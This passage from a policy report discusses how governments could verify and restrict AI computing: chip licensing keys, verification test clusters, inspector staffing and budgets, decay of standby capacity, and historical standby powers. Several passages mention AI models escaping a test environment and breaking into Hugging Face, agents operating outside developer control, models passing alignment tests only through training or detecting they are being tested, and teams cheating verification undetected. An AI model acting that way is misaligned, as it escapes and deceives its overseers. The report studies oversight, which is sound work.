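| Any two | 2 | 2 | 0.016% |
| All three | 1 | 3 | 14% |

Buterin's rule, in the last row, makes permission hardest to forge, but it also lets any one signer stop the world's industrial AI computing, by mistake or under pressure from a government. The worked example on the value of standby capacity counts an accidental stop as a needless restriction, and a 14 per cent chance of one each year would outweigh most of the benefits. Requiring two signatures seems better for a power that governments hope not to use. Longer licences with weekly renewals would also reduce accidents, but would make a deliberate stop slower.

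Shared keys therefore protect against a dishonest or careless signer, but a hacker could still exploit a flaw in the module itself without any signature. Nvidia's objection therefore partly holds.

### The consortium and the test centres

In August 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP) recommended that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the AI industry lead an AI Verification Consortium. No organisation is now responsible for ensuring that verification technology is ready when governments need it. IFP writes that, by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on the subject.

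The consortium would first give researchers hardware to experiment on. One advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack more than $3 million, and an ideal test cluster tens of millions. IFP wants AI companies and data-centre operators to donate equipment that researchers could tamper with and break.

It would also run prize competitions. In the most ambitious one, each team would receive a small cluster and sign mock agreements with the others, such as a promise to run inference but no training. Teams would win prizes for cheating without detection or for proving that another team had cheated. IFP concedes that no competition would match the efforts of a hostile intelligence service.

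The largest project is a fully verifiable data centre, built in stages to show that the separate parts work together on frontier models at an acceptable cost. IFP would keep it separate from a second proposed facility that would protect models from theft, because verification equipment can give attackers extra ways in. RAND, a research organisation, estimates that a facility of the second kind would cost $37 million to $50 million for a trial version and $277 million to $345 million at full scale.

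IFP acknowledges that other countries might trust the technology less if the US government leads the programme, but it puts speed ahead of international support. Lower trust would be a problem for a worldwide halt, since China would have to believe the readings, but it matters less for restrictions inside the United States. The test clusters look worth funding either way, because they cost little and can't stop anyone's work.

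Some of this work has started on a small scale. The power-monitoring experiments on the H200 and the study of false alarms both appeared after IFP's report. In November, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) took up the closely related problem of checking from a chip's electricity supply that a company is running the work it has declared. It cites a public set of H200 recordings in which training is hidden inside declared inference, so other researchers can test their detectors on the same data. It also cites an Amodo Design facility that offers AI chips fitted with measuring instruments for security research, much like the test clusters that IFP wants.

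## Training and keeping government inspectors

A government can have power probes and a chip registry but no inspectors to send. Inspectors would have to visit both data centres and the offices of AI developers, where people decide what the chips do, and few people could inspect both well.

### Inspecting a data centre

Suppose a company declares a site with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Inspectors would sample serial numbers, walk the whole floor, and compare the count with the electricity records. An H100 with its share of the server and cooling uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so the site should draw about 140 megawatts at full load. If the grid operator recorded 200 megawatts, there may be an undeclared hall. But an error of 1 per cent in the expected figure is equivalent to 1,000 chips, so inspectors who relied on power records alone would easily miss a hidden rack.

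The network layout determines how many chips can work on one model. About 160,000 H100s working together would reach the proposed speed limit of 10²⁰ operations per second. A company with that many could declare four separate clusters of 40,000, each far below the limit. Inspectors would have to follow the cables and read the settings of the network switches to confirm that the clusters are separate. They would also have to come back, because technicians could reconnect the clusters after the visit.

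Workload logs list which jobs ran on which chips and for how long. In 30 days, 100,000 chips provide 72 million chip-hours. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in MIRI's draft agreement, takes about 440,000 chip-hours, or 0.6 per cent of that total. Breakdowns and idle time will leave larger gaps than that even in an accurate log, so adding up the hours is unlikely to reveal an undeclared run of this size. Inspectors would need to pick out particular gaps, compare them with power readings from the same hours, and rerun some of the declared jobs.

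### Inspecting a developer

At a developer, inspectors would mostly examine unreleased models, beginning with tests for dangerous abilities. The Institute for Progress explains that running a standard exam isn't enough, because a model's score depends on the tools and instructions it is given. Testers have to experiment to find the set-up that brings out the model's full ability. They then read hundreds of pages of its reasoning to see whether it failed only because a question was faulty or succeeded only by trying every possible answer.

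Inspectors would also ask what the company does with its unreleased models. A precedent is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study by a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. METR assessed the AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and the risk that such agents might operate outside their developers' control. All four companies took part, though no law required them to.

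A government interested in automated AI research could also ask companies for facts they rarely disclose. IFP's list of these includes how much computing goes to experiments designed by AI, how often a person reviews the AI's work, and how far internal models are ahead of public ones. Inspectors could check the answers against the data centre's workload logs.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers security, including the protection of model weights, sealed-off environments for training and testing, reviews of code changes, and automated monitoring of what models have done inside the company. Inspectors could try to defeat each of these measures. A written description of a sealed-off environment is not enough, because OpenAI's models escaped a test environment before they broke into Hugging Face.

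Finally, inspectors would interview staff in private, and employees will speak more freely if the law protects them. Winter and Bullock point out that California's frontier AI law protects employees who disclose information about catastrophic risks only if their job is to assess, manage or address such risks. An engineer who keeps the training cluster running may know most about what it has been used for, but would have to rely on more general laws that cover reports of illegal conduct.

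### Which skills a government can't hire in a crisis

No government has yet tried to assemble such a team at short notice, so the last column of the table is a judgment.

| Task | Who can do it | Available in a crisis? |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Technicians with a few weeks' training | Yes |
| Reading power records | Electrical engineers | Yes, from utilities and other agencies |
| Tracing networks and logs | Data-centre engineers | Partly, since many work for the companies under inspection |
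| Testing security | Specialists from intelligence agencies | Yes, if the agencies will lend them |
| Detecting disguised training | Verification researchers | No, the field has barely 50 people |
| Testing models for dangerous abilities | Evaluators with tests they have already built | No |
| Judging a company's safety argument | Researchers who study how models misbehave | No |

Emergency money would not get the government the people in the last three rows. According to the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, federal pay tops out at around $250,000, a fraction of what industry offers even median AI talent, and hiring is slow. In a crisis, the companies would want the same people at the same time and could outbid any agency.

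Inspectors also need things that take time to build, such as secure rooms, tested evaluations and a record of how each site normally looks. An inspector who first visits a data centre during an emergency can't tell what has changed. Winter and Bullock therefore want governments to hire more top experts than today's rules require. That is sensible, though experts with too little to do may leave or fall behind.

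### What four agencies have now

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the US Commerce Department. The Institute for Progress puts CAISI's funding for fiscal year 2026 at about $15 million. Congress appropriated up to $10 million, and the rest came from a federal loan for technology projects. The Institute for Progress estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year in total, so $15 million would pay for about 43 technical employees, with nothing left for computing.

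CAISI also has a weak legal basis. The America First Policy Institute notes that Congress has not authorised it by statute, and it tests models under voluntary agreements. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the commerce secretary renamed it and shifted its mandate towards national security, and a later secretary could change both again. Access to models is uneven elsewhere in government too. Weeks after Anthropic released Claude Mythos, a model that can carry out large cyberattacks by itself, the federal agency that defends critical infrastructure still could not use it.

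Britain's AI Security Institute gets roughly ten times as much funding as CAISI, according to Winter and Bullock, which would be $100 million to $150 million a year. Two successive governments have measured the institute's success partly by how many researchers it hires from frontier companies. It shares results from its tests of unreleased models with CAISI, and the two sometimes test a model together. But ministers created it as a research body rather than a regulator, and most of the companies it studies are headquartered in the United States.

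The EU AI Office has the strongest legal powers over developers. It is part of the European Commission, which under the AI Act can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts it appoints, and fine the provider. Companies that follow the Act's code of practice write a safety report on each model. But the office struggles to fill technical posts. Winter and Bullock blame pay, slow procedures and political pressure to hire proportionally from every member state. The office would also have difficulty inspecting a company's premises in San Francisco without American help.

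The US Bureau of Industry and Security can refuse an export licence or attach conditions to it, which makes it the natural employer for people who look for chips abroad. It knows much less about AI models developed in the US. A rule proposed during the Biden administration would have required developers to tell the bureau the results of their safety tests and how they protected their model weights. Developers suggested changes but did not object to the basic idea. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

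### What $84 million a year would buy

The best-known plan for enlarging CAISI is the Institute for Progress's proposal for 184 staff and at least $84 million a year. At $350,000 each, the staff would cost $64.4 million. The Institute adds 10 per cent for overhead, which makes $70.8 million, then 10 per cent of that subtotal for outside contracts and 8 per cent for computing, which brings the total to $83.6 million.

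| Plan for CAISI | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Funding in fiscal 2026 | About $15 million |
| Institute for Progress, limited version | $26 million |
| White House request for fiscal 2027 | $27 million |
| America First Policy Institute | $50–100 million |
| Institute for Progress, equipped version | $84 million |
| Federation of American Scientists | $67–155 million, plus $155–275 million to set up |

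The most expensive plan, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, would cost $84 million and includes high-security computing facilities. It budgets only about $5.7 million a year for computing, the amount Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure roughly every 75 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. With that money, CAISI could test models but could not retrain one to check a company's account of how it was made.

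The Institute for Progress's cost estimate assumes a salary of $195,200 for everyone, the top of the ordinary federal scale, and the institute concedes that this understates the cost of senior technical staff. The estimate also assumes that evaluations can run for many years before they need major updates, freeing the staff who built them for other work. That looks optimistic, because the models being tested change every few months.

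None of these 184 people would be a data-centre inspector. They would build and run evaluations, follow AI progress at home and abroad, and work with companies and standards bodies. Inspectors who had to confirm that a company's chips stayed unplugged would need to be on site day and night. Covering one post for all 168 hours of the week takes about five people, allowing for leave and training. Keeping one inspector on site at each of 40 data centres would therefore take about 200 people, more than the whole enlarged CAISI.

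Britain spends a far larger share of its budget on such an institute than the United States does. The Institute for Progress (IFP) calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match that share. IFP calls 184 staff a minimum and thinks that managing a response to automated AI research would take substantially more staff.

Congress has done little beyond the $10 million. Members have reintroduced the EPIC Act, which would create a foundation to let companies and philanthropists support NIST's work, including fellowships at CAISI. A bill by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would set up a federal programme to evaluate models, but Winter and Bullock wrote in April that nobody gave it a serious chance. The administration could move money to CAISI from elsewhere in NIST. That would be harder if Congress accepted the White House's proposal to cut NIST's budget by $993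 million, which Government Executive (2026) reported in April.

### Residents, examiners, reservists and auditors

One way governments keep experts close to a dangerous or complicated business is to station inspectors on site. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done this at nuclear power plants since the late 1970s. A resident inspector sees the plant on ordinary days, notices when something changes, and can enter without the owner's invitation. Inspectors may come to identify with the people they inspect, so the commission limits how long they can stay at one plant. Rotation would be more awkward in AI, because an inspector who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic would bring knowledge of OpenAI's trade secrets along with useful comparisons.

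Bank examiners' work is closer to what inspecting an AI developer would require, because they judge a company's records and its reasoning about risk as well as its equipment. They too can become deferential. David Beim, a Columbia University professor, reviewed the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's supervision in 2009 and found examiners reluctant to challenge the banks. One person he interviewed reported seeing regulatory capture set in within three weeks on site.

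IFP wants CAISI to place staff inside frontier companies in a similar way. Sending six people to each of the six companies that signed the White House accord would take 36 people, about a fifth of the proposed staff of 184. CAISI could spare that many, and they would learn things in normal times that an emergency team could not learn quickly.

A reserve corps would cost less. Winter and Bullock suggest a list of private-sector experts whom the government could call on for advice in an emergency, or a change in the law on temporary federal postings so that more people can come from companies. Reservists would keep their skills current by working on frontier AI every day. But many would own shares in the company under inspection or in one of its rivals, and if the government excluded all of them, it would probably lose the people it most needed. A reserve therefore seems better suited to giving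 advice and building tests than to deciding whether a company has broken a rule. Reservists would also need security clearances and joint exercises in advance to be of much use in an emergency.

Companies have adopted third-party auditors first. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access like that of its own employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture. It says that evaluators need expertise and independence, and should not own equity in the company they evaluate.

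Amodei compared this arrangement to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that accounting rules would probably disqualify auditors with such ties, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

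The last objection is the strongest, because a bank can't dismiss its government supervisor. The first is harder to assess. METR has since published findings that were uncomfortable for Anthropic, which is some evidence that friendship hasn't stopped it from criticizing the company, though nobody outside can know what a less friendly reviewer would have written. A government could answer the objection about access by appointing the auditors itself and giving them a legal right to enter. The EU's power to appoint experts partly does this. The government would still need capable staff of its own to choose the auditors and recognize poor work.

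### What METR could conclude from partial access

METR reviewed Anthropic's own risk assessments several times in 2026, with different amounts of access. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated AI research. METR published its original review alongside an updated one that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make. So even reviewers with no power over a company can help improve its argument.

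The October review covered misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the internal version of Anthropic's August report, and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove any passage, but removed nothing.

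They agreed with Anthropic that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was probably low. Their main reason was that the models were not capable enough, not that Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

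Reviewers who can read only a company's confidential report can find gaps in its argument and places where the public version is too flattering, but they can't find out what the company left out of both versions or failed to notice. Reassurance based on a model's limited abilities doesn't extend to more capable models, so a government would need a new review for each one.

In November METR reported on a deeper investigation, for which Anthropic had shared a private version of its August report and extensive other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again found that the catastrophic risk was low, this time for the models of 15 July, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. The October and November reviews covered different parts of the report, so access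 alone does not explain why their conclusions differ. Still, a government would want its inspectors to find out whether a company has passed a warning threshold.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep out information that could speed up other developers. METR could publish its overall conclusions and state where redactions had affected them, but the public could not check the redacted evidence. A good reason for governments to employ inspectors with clearances is that they could pass such evidence to the officials deciding whether to restrict AI.

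But even full access left researchers at both METR and Anthropic unsure how to put the evidence together, because much of it had several plausible interpretations. Cotra (2026) had warned of this in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies seldom make claims precise enough to verify. A model may do well on alignment tests only because training taught it to pass them. Inspectors can learn to count chips from a manual, but no manual yet exists for judging loss-of-control risk, so a government that wants inspectors who can judge it will have to fund research as well as salaries.

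### What state laws add

State laws give inspectors and auditors some material to learn from. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027, with a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

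IFP writes that neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose the break-in at Hugging Face, and that neither requires any specific information about automated AI research. Winter and Bullock write that state governments generally can't handle the most sensitive information securely, so detailed reports should go to a federal agency. The FRONTIER Act, which members of Congress introduced in July 2026, would require developers to regularly send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models.

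Illinois will do the most to create a profession of AI auditors. Its law, SB 315, is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law will give auditors regular work that does not depend on a company's goodwill. The audits begin in 2028, and leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI research will be fully automated by then.

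## How unused capacity decays

A government might have to keep its capacity to restrict AI ready for years before needing it, and might never need it. Other standby capacities have decayed during such waits. Legislators stopped funding them because nothing had happened, staff lost skills they never practised, equipment aged, and planners kept preparing for a threat that had changed.

### Budgets in quiet years

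The US Strategic National Stockpile holds drugs and medical equipment for emergencies. During the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic, it distributed 85 million N95 respirators, masks that filter out most airborne particles, according to The Press Democrat's *Face masks in the national stockpile have not been substantially replenished*. CBS News' *Face mask shortage in stockpile becomes political issue in election year* puts the number nearer 99 million. Congress had paid for the protective gear with emergency funding. Manufacturers urged the government to restock at once, but the stockpile's regular budget was only about $600 million a year, and its managers put lifesaving drugs and equipment first, according to The Fiscal Times' *Number of the Day* (2020).

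In February 2020 the stockpile had 12 million unexpired N95s, while officials estimated that a severe outbreak would require 3.5 billion, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Much-needed supplies for responding to COVID-19 remain limited*. The health department placed its first bulk order on 12 March and expected no big deliveries until the end of April, Fortune (2020) reported. If the managers had replaced all 85 million masks, they would still have had less than 3 per cent of the estimated need, but those masks would have helped hospitals through the seven weeks between the order and the expected deliveries.

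Legislators can also cut funding because they do not want anyone to use the capacity. The United States last tested a nuclear weapon in 1992, but a president can still order a test. Staying ready cost an estimated $17.5 million a year, and the government spent an average of $15.7 million a year from 2004 to 2009, according to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Audit of Test Readiness at the Nevada Test Site* (2009). A congressional committee then praised the nuclear weapons agency for requesting no dedicated money, because diplomatic concerns and local opposition ruled out testing. Legislators who oppose restrictions on AI would have the same reason to cut a chip registry's budget, even if it cost little.

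### Skills without practice

Since 1993 US policy has required the government to be able to test a nuclear weapon within 24 to 36 months of a president's order. By 2002 the Nevada test site and its contractors had lost nearly half their staff with testing experience in five years, and the remaining staff could not fill at least 36 of 209 key positions, according to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *National Nuclear Security Administration's Test Readiness Program* (2002).

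Seven years later they could not fill 34 of 183 positions, even after the contractor assigned 46 people to more than one. Of the 122 people it considered qualified, 30 had never worked on an underground test. The National Nuclear Security Administration (2007) wrote in a fact sheet that its rules required full-scale exercises, but the 2009 auditors found that training consisted of tabletop exercises and lunchtime seminars.

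The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025) still gave the official lead time as 24 to 36 months, although the site's contractor had estimated in 2009 that the safety studies alone would take nearly four years. Site managers were confident they could meet the deadline with staff from their other experiments. Nobody can settle the disagreement without a test. The time needed also depends on whether the safety rules apply, since a president could declare a national emergency and waive them.

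### Equipment in storage

The 2002 auditors found more than 30,000 pieces of diagnostic equipment in storage in Nevada, and they judged most of the stored equipment and materials obsolete and irreplaceable. The contractor demonstrated its readiness with a computer simulation, but it modelled tests as they were carried out in 1992. *Ready, Set, Getting to Go* (Steeves, 2020) reports that the large crane that lowered the test devices had been salvaged by 2020. The special cables that keep radioactive gas from escaping had lain in the desert for almost 30 years, and no manufacturer could supply new ones.

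Newer equipment can fail through neglect. In April 2020 the federal government had 10,000 ventilators in reserve, but another 2,109, or 17 per cent of the total, were unavailable. The maintenance contract had lapsed the previous summer and a dispute had delayed the next contractor, according to The New York Times' *A Ventilator Stockpile, With One Hitch* (2020). The stockpile now has every ventilator serviced annually, twice as often as the manufacturer recommends, according to ASPR's *SNS held Ventilator Maintenance*.

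### Plans for a different emergency

In October 2016, about 950 British officials and health workers rehearsed an influenza pandemic for three days in an exercise called Cygnus. It showed that the country's plans and resources could not cope with a severe pandemic. The government had completed only eight of the exercise's 22 recommendations when Covid-19 arrived, partly because it had moved staff to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal.

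Completing all 22 would not have fixed a deeper problem. Hallett (2024), in *Module 1*, the first report of the UK's Covid Inquiry, concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Its only pandemic strategy, written in 2011 for influenza, focused on coping with a virus's effects rather than stopping its spread. More hospital and care capacity would have helped in either an influenza or a coronavirus pandemic, but the influenza plan gave officials little reason to prepare mass testing or quarantine.

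A government could make the same mistake with AI. It might rehearse stopping a huge training run in a known data centre, and then face a stolen model running on rented chips in several countries.

### The test-ban monitoring network

The strongest counterexample also comes from nuclear testing. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 but is still not in force, because it lacks ratification by nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it, including the United States, China and Russia. Yet the network for detecting violations, which the CTBTO runs from Vienna, has operated for decades. At the end of 2025 it had 293 certified stations out of a planned 321, according to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The CTBTO had 325 staff and a budget of $139 million.

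The network has lasted partly because it does the same job whether or not the treaty is in force. Stations send data every day, so their operators notice faults long before a crisis. The network has also had real explosions to detect, including six North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017.

Everyday uses give countries another reason to keep the monitoring network. According to CTBTO's *Tsunami Early Warning*, data from 164 stations reach national tsunami warning centres almost immediately. Twenty-two countries have signed agreements for this service, and researchers use the recordings to study marine life and the climate. CTBTO (2025) reported that Italy and the European Union helped restore data from two Indonesian stations in 2025, which also strengthened Indonesia's tsunami warnings.

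Funding is probably a bigger reason for the network's survival than civil use. Most of the money comes from contributions owed by the treaty's 187 signatories, so no single legislature can close the network by cutting one budget line. This protection is weakening. Signatories had paid 84 per cent of the dollar part of their 2025 contributions by the end of the year, down from 95 per cent a year earlier, and the CTBTO's 2026 budget does not rise with inflation. The CTBTO worked on 62 renewal projects in 2025 and warned that it could not keep running equipment past its useful life. Stations in developing countries have had particular trouble where the host country has to pay for upkeep.

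The CTBTO's capacity for on-site inspections really is dormant. Nobody can demand an inspection until the treaty is in force, so the inspectors only practise. They held large field exercises in 2008 and 2014 and then none until October 2026, when about 250 experts went to Namibia with 150 tonnes of equipment, according to Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026). Between exercises, the CTBTO suspends the status of everyone on its inspector roster until they pass two timed tests.

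### How fast AI capacity would go out of date

The physics of a nuclear explosion has not changed since 1992, but AI chips and models change constantly, so unused capacity to restrict AI would probably decay faster. The estimates in the table are rough, and nobody has measured these rates.

| Capacity | Time until half is out of date | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry that adds no new chips | 1 year | The world's AI computing power doubles every year |
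| Existing registry entries that nobody updates | 6 to 7 years | A tenth of the chips fail or change hands each year |
| Hardware control that makers leave out of new chips | 1 year | Computing power doubles every year |
| An inspector's knowledge of data centres | 2 years | A new chip architecture arrives every two years |
| An inspector's knowledge of models | 6 to 12 months | Developers release new models every few months |

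A lapse in the registry would matter sooner than the table suggests. Epoch AI's total for the end of 2025 was equivalent to 15.7 million H100s. If it doubles in a year, the world adds the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, enough to train a frontier model, in less than four days. Most chips go to large data centres that inspectors could find, and a government could fill a short gap from the manufacturers' sales records. After a gap of several years, resellers may no longer have the records it needs.

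Engineers have to redesign hardware controls for new chips. Nvidia introduced its Hopper architecture in 2022, Blackwell in 2024 and Vera Rubin in 2026. CNAS estimated that companies would need 18 months to four years to make a security module strong enough, so engineers who start with one architecture may finish one or two architectures later. A lock in an old chip works until someone finds a flaw, which may make every chip with the same lock vulnerable at once. Governments would therefore have to pay for a permanent design and repair team.

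Inspectors can keep counting chips and tracing cables for years with occasional retraining, but their instruments may become outdated sooner. Researchers used an H200, a Hopper chip, to test the power probe that detects AI training, so they would have to repeat the work on newer chips. Skill in testing models probably fades fastest. An evaluator who returns after a year away would face several new generations of models, some of which might pass the old tests easily or detect that they are being tested.

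Decay affects whether the capacity is worth building. The worked example on the value of standby capacity gave it a net value of 4.2, assuming a 50 per cent chance of a timely warning and a needless restriction in one in ten safe cases. Suppose the capacity has probability d of still working against a real danger, while the risk of needless restriction stays the same. Its net value is then 7d − 2.8, which reaches zero when d is 40 per cent. Raising d from 40 to 100 per cent would add 4.2, more than four times the cost of building the capacity, so a government that pays for construction should be willing to pay a good deal for upkeep. It also needs to know d, because officials who wrongly believe they can act later may wait too long.

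### Exercises, protected funding and published tests

Regular exercises reveal decay, but Cygnus shows that officials can learn of a problem and leave it unsolved. Exercises must also cover the whole task. Steeves quotes a Sandia National Laboratories scientist who compares partial practice to an athlete training a fifth of the necessary skills and expecting to perform fully on game day. For AI, officials could pick 300 chips at random from the registry every six months and measure how long inspectors take to find them. They could also pay a company to disconnect a cluster while inspectors confirm the shutdown. Some exercises should involve emergencies that the current plan doesn't cover.

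Protected funding would have helped most with the masks, whose replacement depended on new money from Congress. In Nevada, managers with a shrinking budget had to choose between training people and modernising instruments, and they chose the instruments. The CTBTO has a separate capital investment fund, from which it spent $23.5 million in 2025. But guaranteed funding can also go towards maintaining obsolete equipment, so someone has to check how it is spent.

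The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* say that governments should publish the findings of each emergency exercise within three months, unless national security prevents it. According to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*, an action plan should follow within six months. The British government did not publish its report on Exercise Cygnus until October 2020, four years later.

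Publishing test results works better when someone independent does the testing. The US energy secretary has been legally required to report to Congress on nuclear test readiness every odd-numbered year since 2009, according to the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Test Readiness* (2011), but the inspector general's auditors counted the unfilled positions. An AI agency could let outside auditors publish how many of the 300 chips its inspectors found, while keeping the search methods secret from smugglers.

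### What everyday use preserves

Everyday use is the most reliable of these remedies, because people who depend on a system complain when it breaks. Customs officers could use a chip registry to catch smugglers, and owners could use it to recover stolen chips. A security module could protect companies' models from theft as well as enforce licences. Inspectors could check security at AI companies when there are no restrictions to enforce.

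But everyday use preserves only the parts of a capacity that people use. Between 1992 and May 2024, the United States carried out 34 experiments that compressed plutonium without causing a nuclear explosion. These kept some weapons scientists in practice, and one at Los Alamos told Steeves that working without full tests had improved their understanding of the weapons in some ways. But the expertise needed to contain an underground explosion had greatly diminished, and a retired Los Alamos specialist told Steeves that it would soon be almost gone. Similarly, a registry that officials used only to enforce export controls might stay accurate for chips in Malaysia but list none in Virginia.

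Everyday use also makes the capacity less dormant. A seismometer that helps warn of tsunamis restricts nobody, but officials who use a registry every week to block sales are already restricting AI and may find it easier to adopt stricter measures. Governments can choose uses for the registry and the inspectors that mostly gather information. A power to stop AI work has no comparable harmless use, so governments would have to maintain it through exercises.

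## What happened to standby powers in other fields

Exercises and funding keep a power usable, but somebody still has to decide to use it. Legislators and diplomats have created standby powers in economic policy, arms control, banking and military service. Officials used one of the six described here within a year and another after ten years, and have never used some of the others.

### A price freeze the president had ruled out

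In August 1970, with US inflation climbing, Congress gave the president authority to control prices, rents and wages. Richard Nixon did not want it, and signed the Economic Stabilization Act only because Congress had attached it to the renewal of a law he needed for defence production. In his *Statement on Signing Bill Extending the Defense Production Act* (1970), Nixon recalled saying that he did not intend to use the authority, and told Congress to make controls mandatory if it wanted them. The House had rejected mandatory controls by 270 votes to 11. Shultz, Nixon's budget director at the time, recalled in *Dreams Can Be Nightmares* (2017) that Congress was in effect handing the president the tools and leaving the job to him.

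The act let the president issue whatever orders he thought appropriate, without another vote by Congress. He first used it in March 1971, to restrain wages in the construction industry. On 15 August 1971, a year to the day after the act became law, he froze nearly all prices, rents and wages for 90 days.

Nixon still did not believe in controls. UDaily's *Nixon tapes research unearths surprises* describes a study of his White House tapes by two economists, Burton Abrams and James Butkiewicz. In February 1971 Nixon said that controls would not work, that people adopted them for "cosmetic reasons", and that it was too early for those. By August the election was less than 15 months away, and his treasury secretary, John Connally, told him that a freeze would show the average person he meant business. Abrams and Butkiewicz conclude that Nixon accepted long-term economic damage to win re-election.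 According to their abstract, which Econlib (2016) reprints, he also wanted the freeze to draw headlines away from his decision to stop exchanging dollars for gold.

His officials had made almost no preparations. The *Economic Report of the President* (1972), in its chapter on inflation control, explains that any visible planning would have led companies and unions to raise prices and wages before the controls began. The Office of Emergency Preparedness, an existing agency with 300 employees, ran the freeze with part-time help from other departments, including 2,500 tax officials. They answered about a million inquiries and granted five of nearly 6,000 requests for exemptions. In more than 85,000 spot checks, they found over 90 per cent compliance. The report, in which the administration was assessing its own work, calls this record outstandingly effective.

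AI companies would have a similar reason to act early. If they saw a government preparing a halt, they might stockpile chips or bring forward large training runs. However, the government could not improvise the staff for a halt as Nixon's officials did, because tax officials, who can check prices, can't judge whether a model is dangerous.

The freeze was hugely popular, according to Shultz, and hard to end. Nixon had called it temporary in his *Address to the Nation Outlining a New Economic Policy* (1971), but some controls lasted until April 1974, about 11 times as long as the original 90 days. He imposed a second price freeze in June 1973, against Shultz's advice. In *The 1971-1974 Controls Program and the Price Level*, Blinder and Newton (1981) estimate that the controls had lowered prices other than food and energy by 3 to 4 per cent by February 1974, but that prices then caught up quickly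 and ended between zero and 2 per cent below where they would otherwise have been. Other economists reached different estimates, and one found that the controls eventually raised prices.

### UN sanctions on Iran that no veto could stop

In July 2015 the UN Security Council endorsed a nuclear agreement between Iran and the major powers. Its resolution 2231 suspended earlier sanctions but provided a way to restore them, known as snapback, if Iran broke its commitments. New sanctions normally need nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member, so Russia or China could have blocked them.

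Resolution 2231 reversed this. UN News (2025) explained that once a participant in the agreement reported a significant breach, the Council had 30 days to adopt a resolution continuing the sanctions relief. If it did not, the old sanctions returned automatically. Any permanent member could therefore end the relief by vetoing that resolution, and the others could not use their vetoes to prevent this.

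The United States tried to use snapback in 2020, two years after leaving the agreement. Most Council members said the United States was no longer a participant, and they did not treat the sanctions as restored. France, Germany and the United Kingdom had stayed in, and they gave formal notice on 28 August 2025, according to *Iran* (2025), a statement from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. The power would have expired 51 days later. The three countries had offered to extend it if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its obligations to UN nuclear inspectors and dealt with concerns about its enriched uranium. Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* reports that the three countries said Iran did not engage seriously with the offer.

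On 19 September four members voted to continue the relief, nine voted against and two abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. Nine votes would have been just enough to pass an ordinary resolution imposing sanctions, but Russia and China, which both supported Iran, could have vetoed it. A week later the Council rejected their proposal for a six-month extension by the same margin, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. The sanctions returned on 27 September.

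Russia and China deny that this was legal. They could not prevent the sanctions from returning, but they could stop the Council from staffing the bodies that monitor them. In April 2026 they rejected the proposed members of an expert panel, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026) reported that the sanctions committee still had no chair by September. Russia and China then vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate that 11 Council members supported, according to the Associated Press's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026).

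The dispute also held up the appointment of leaders for the Council's other committees for about eight months, the longest such delay in its history, according to The National's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight month deadlock* (2026). In October, the United States was seeking a new multilateral body to monitor the sanctions (Massoud, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*, 2026).

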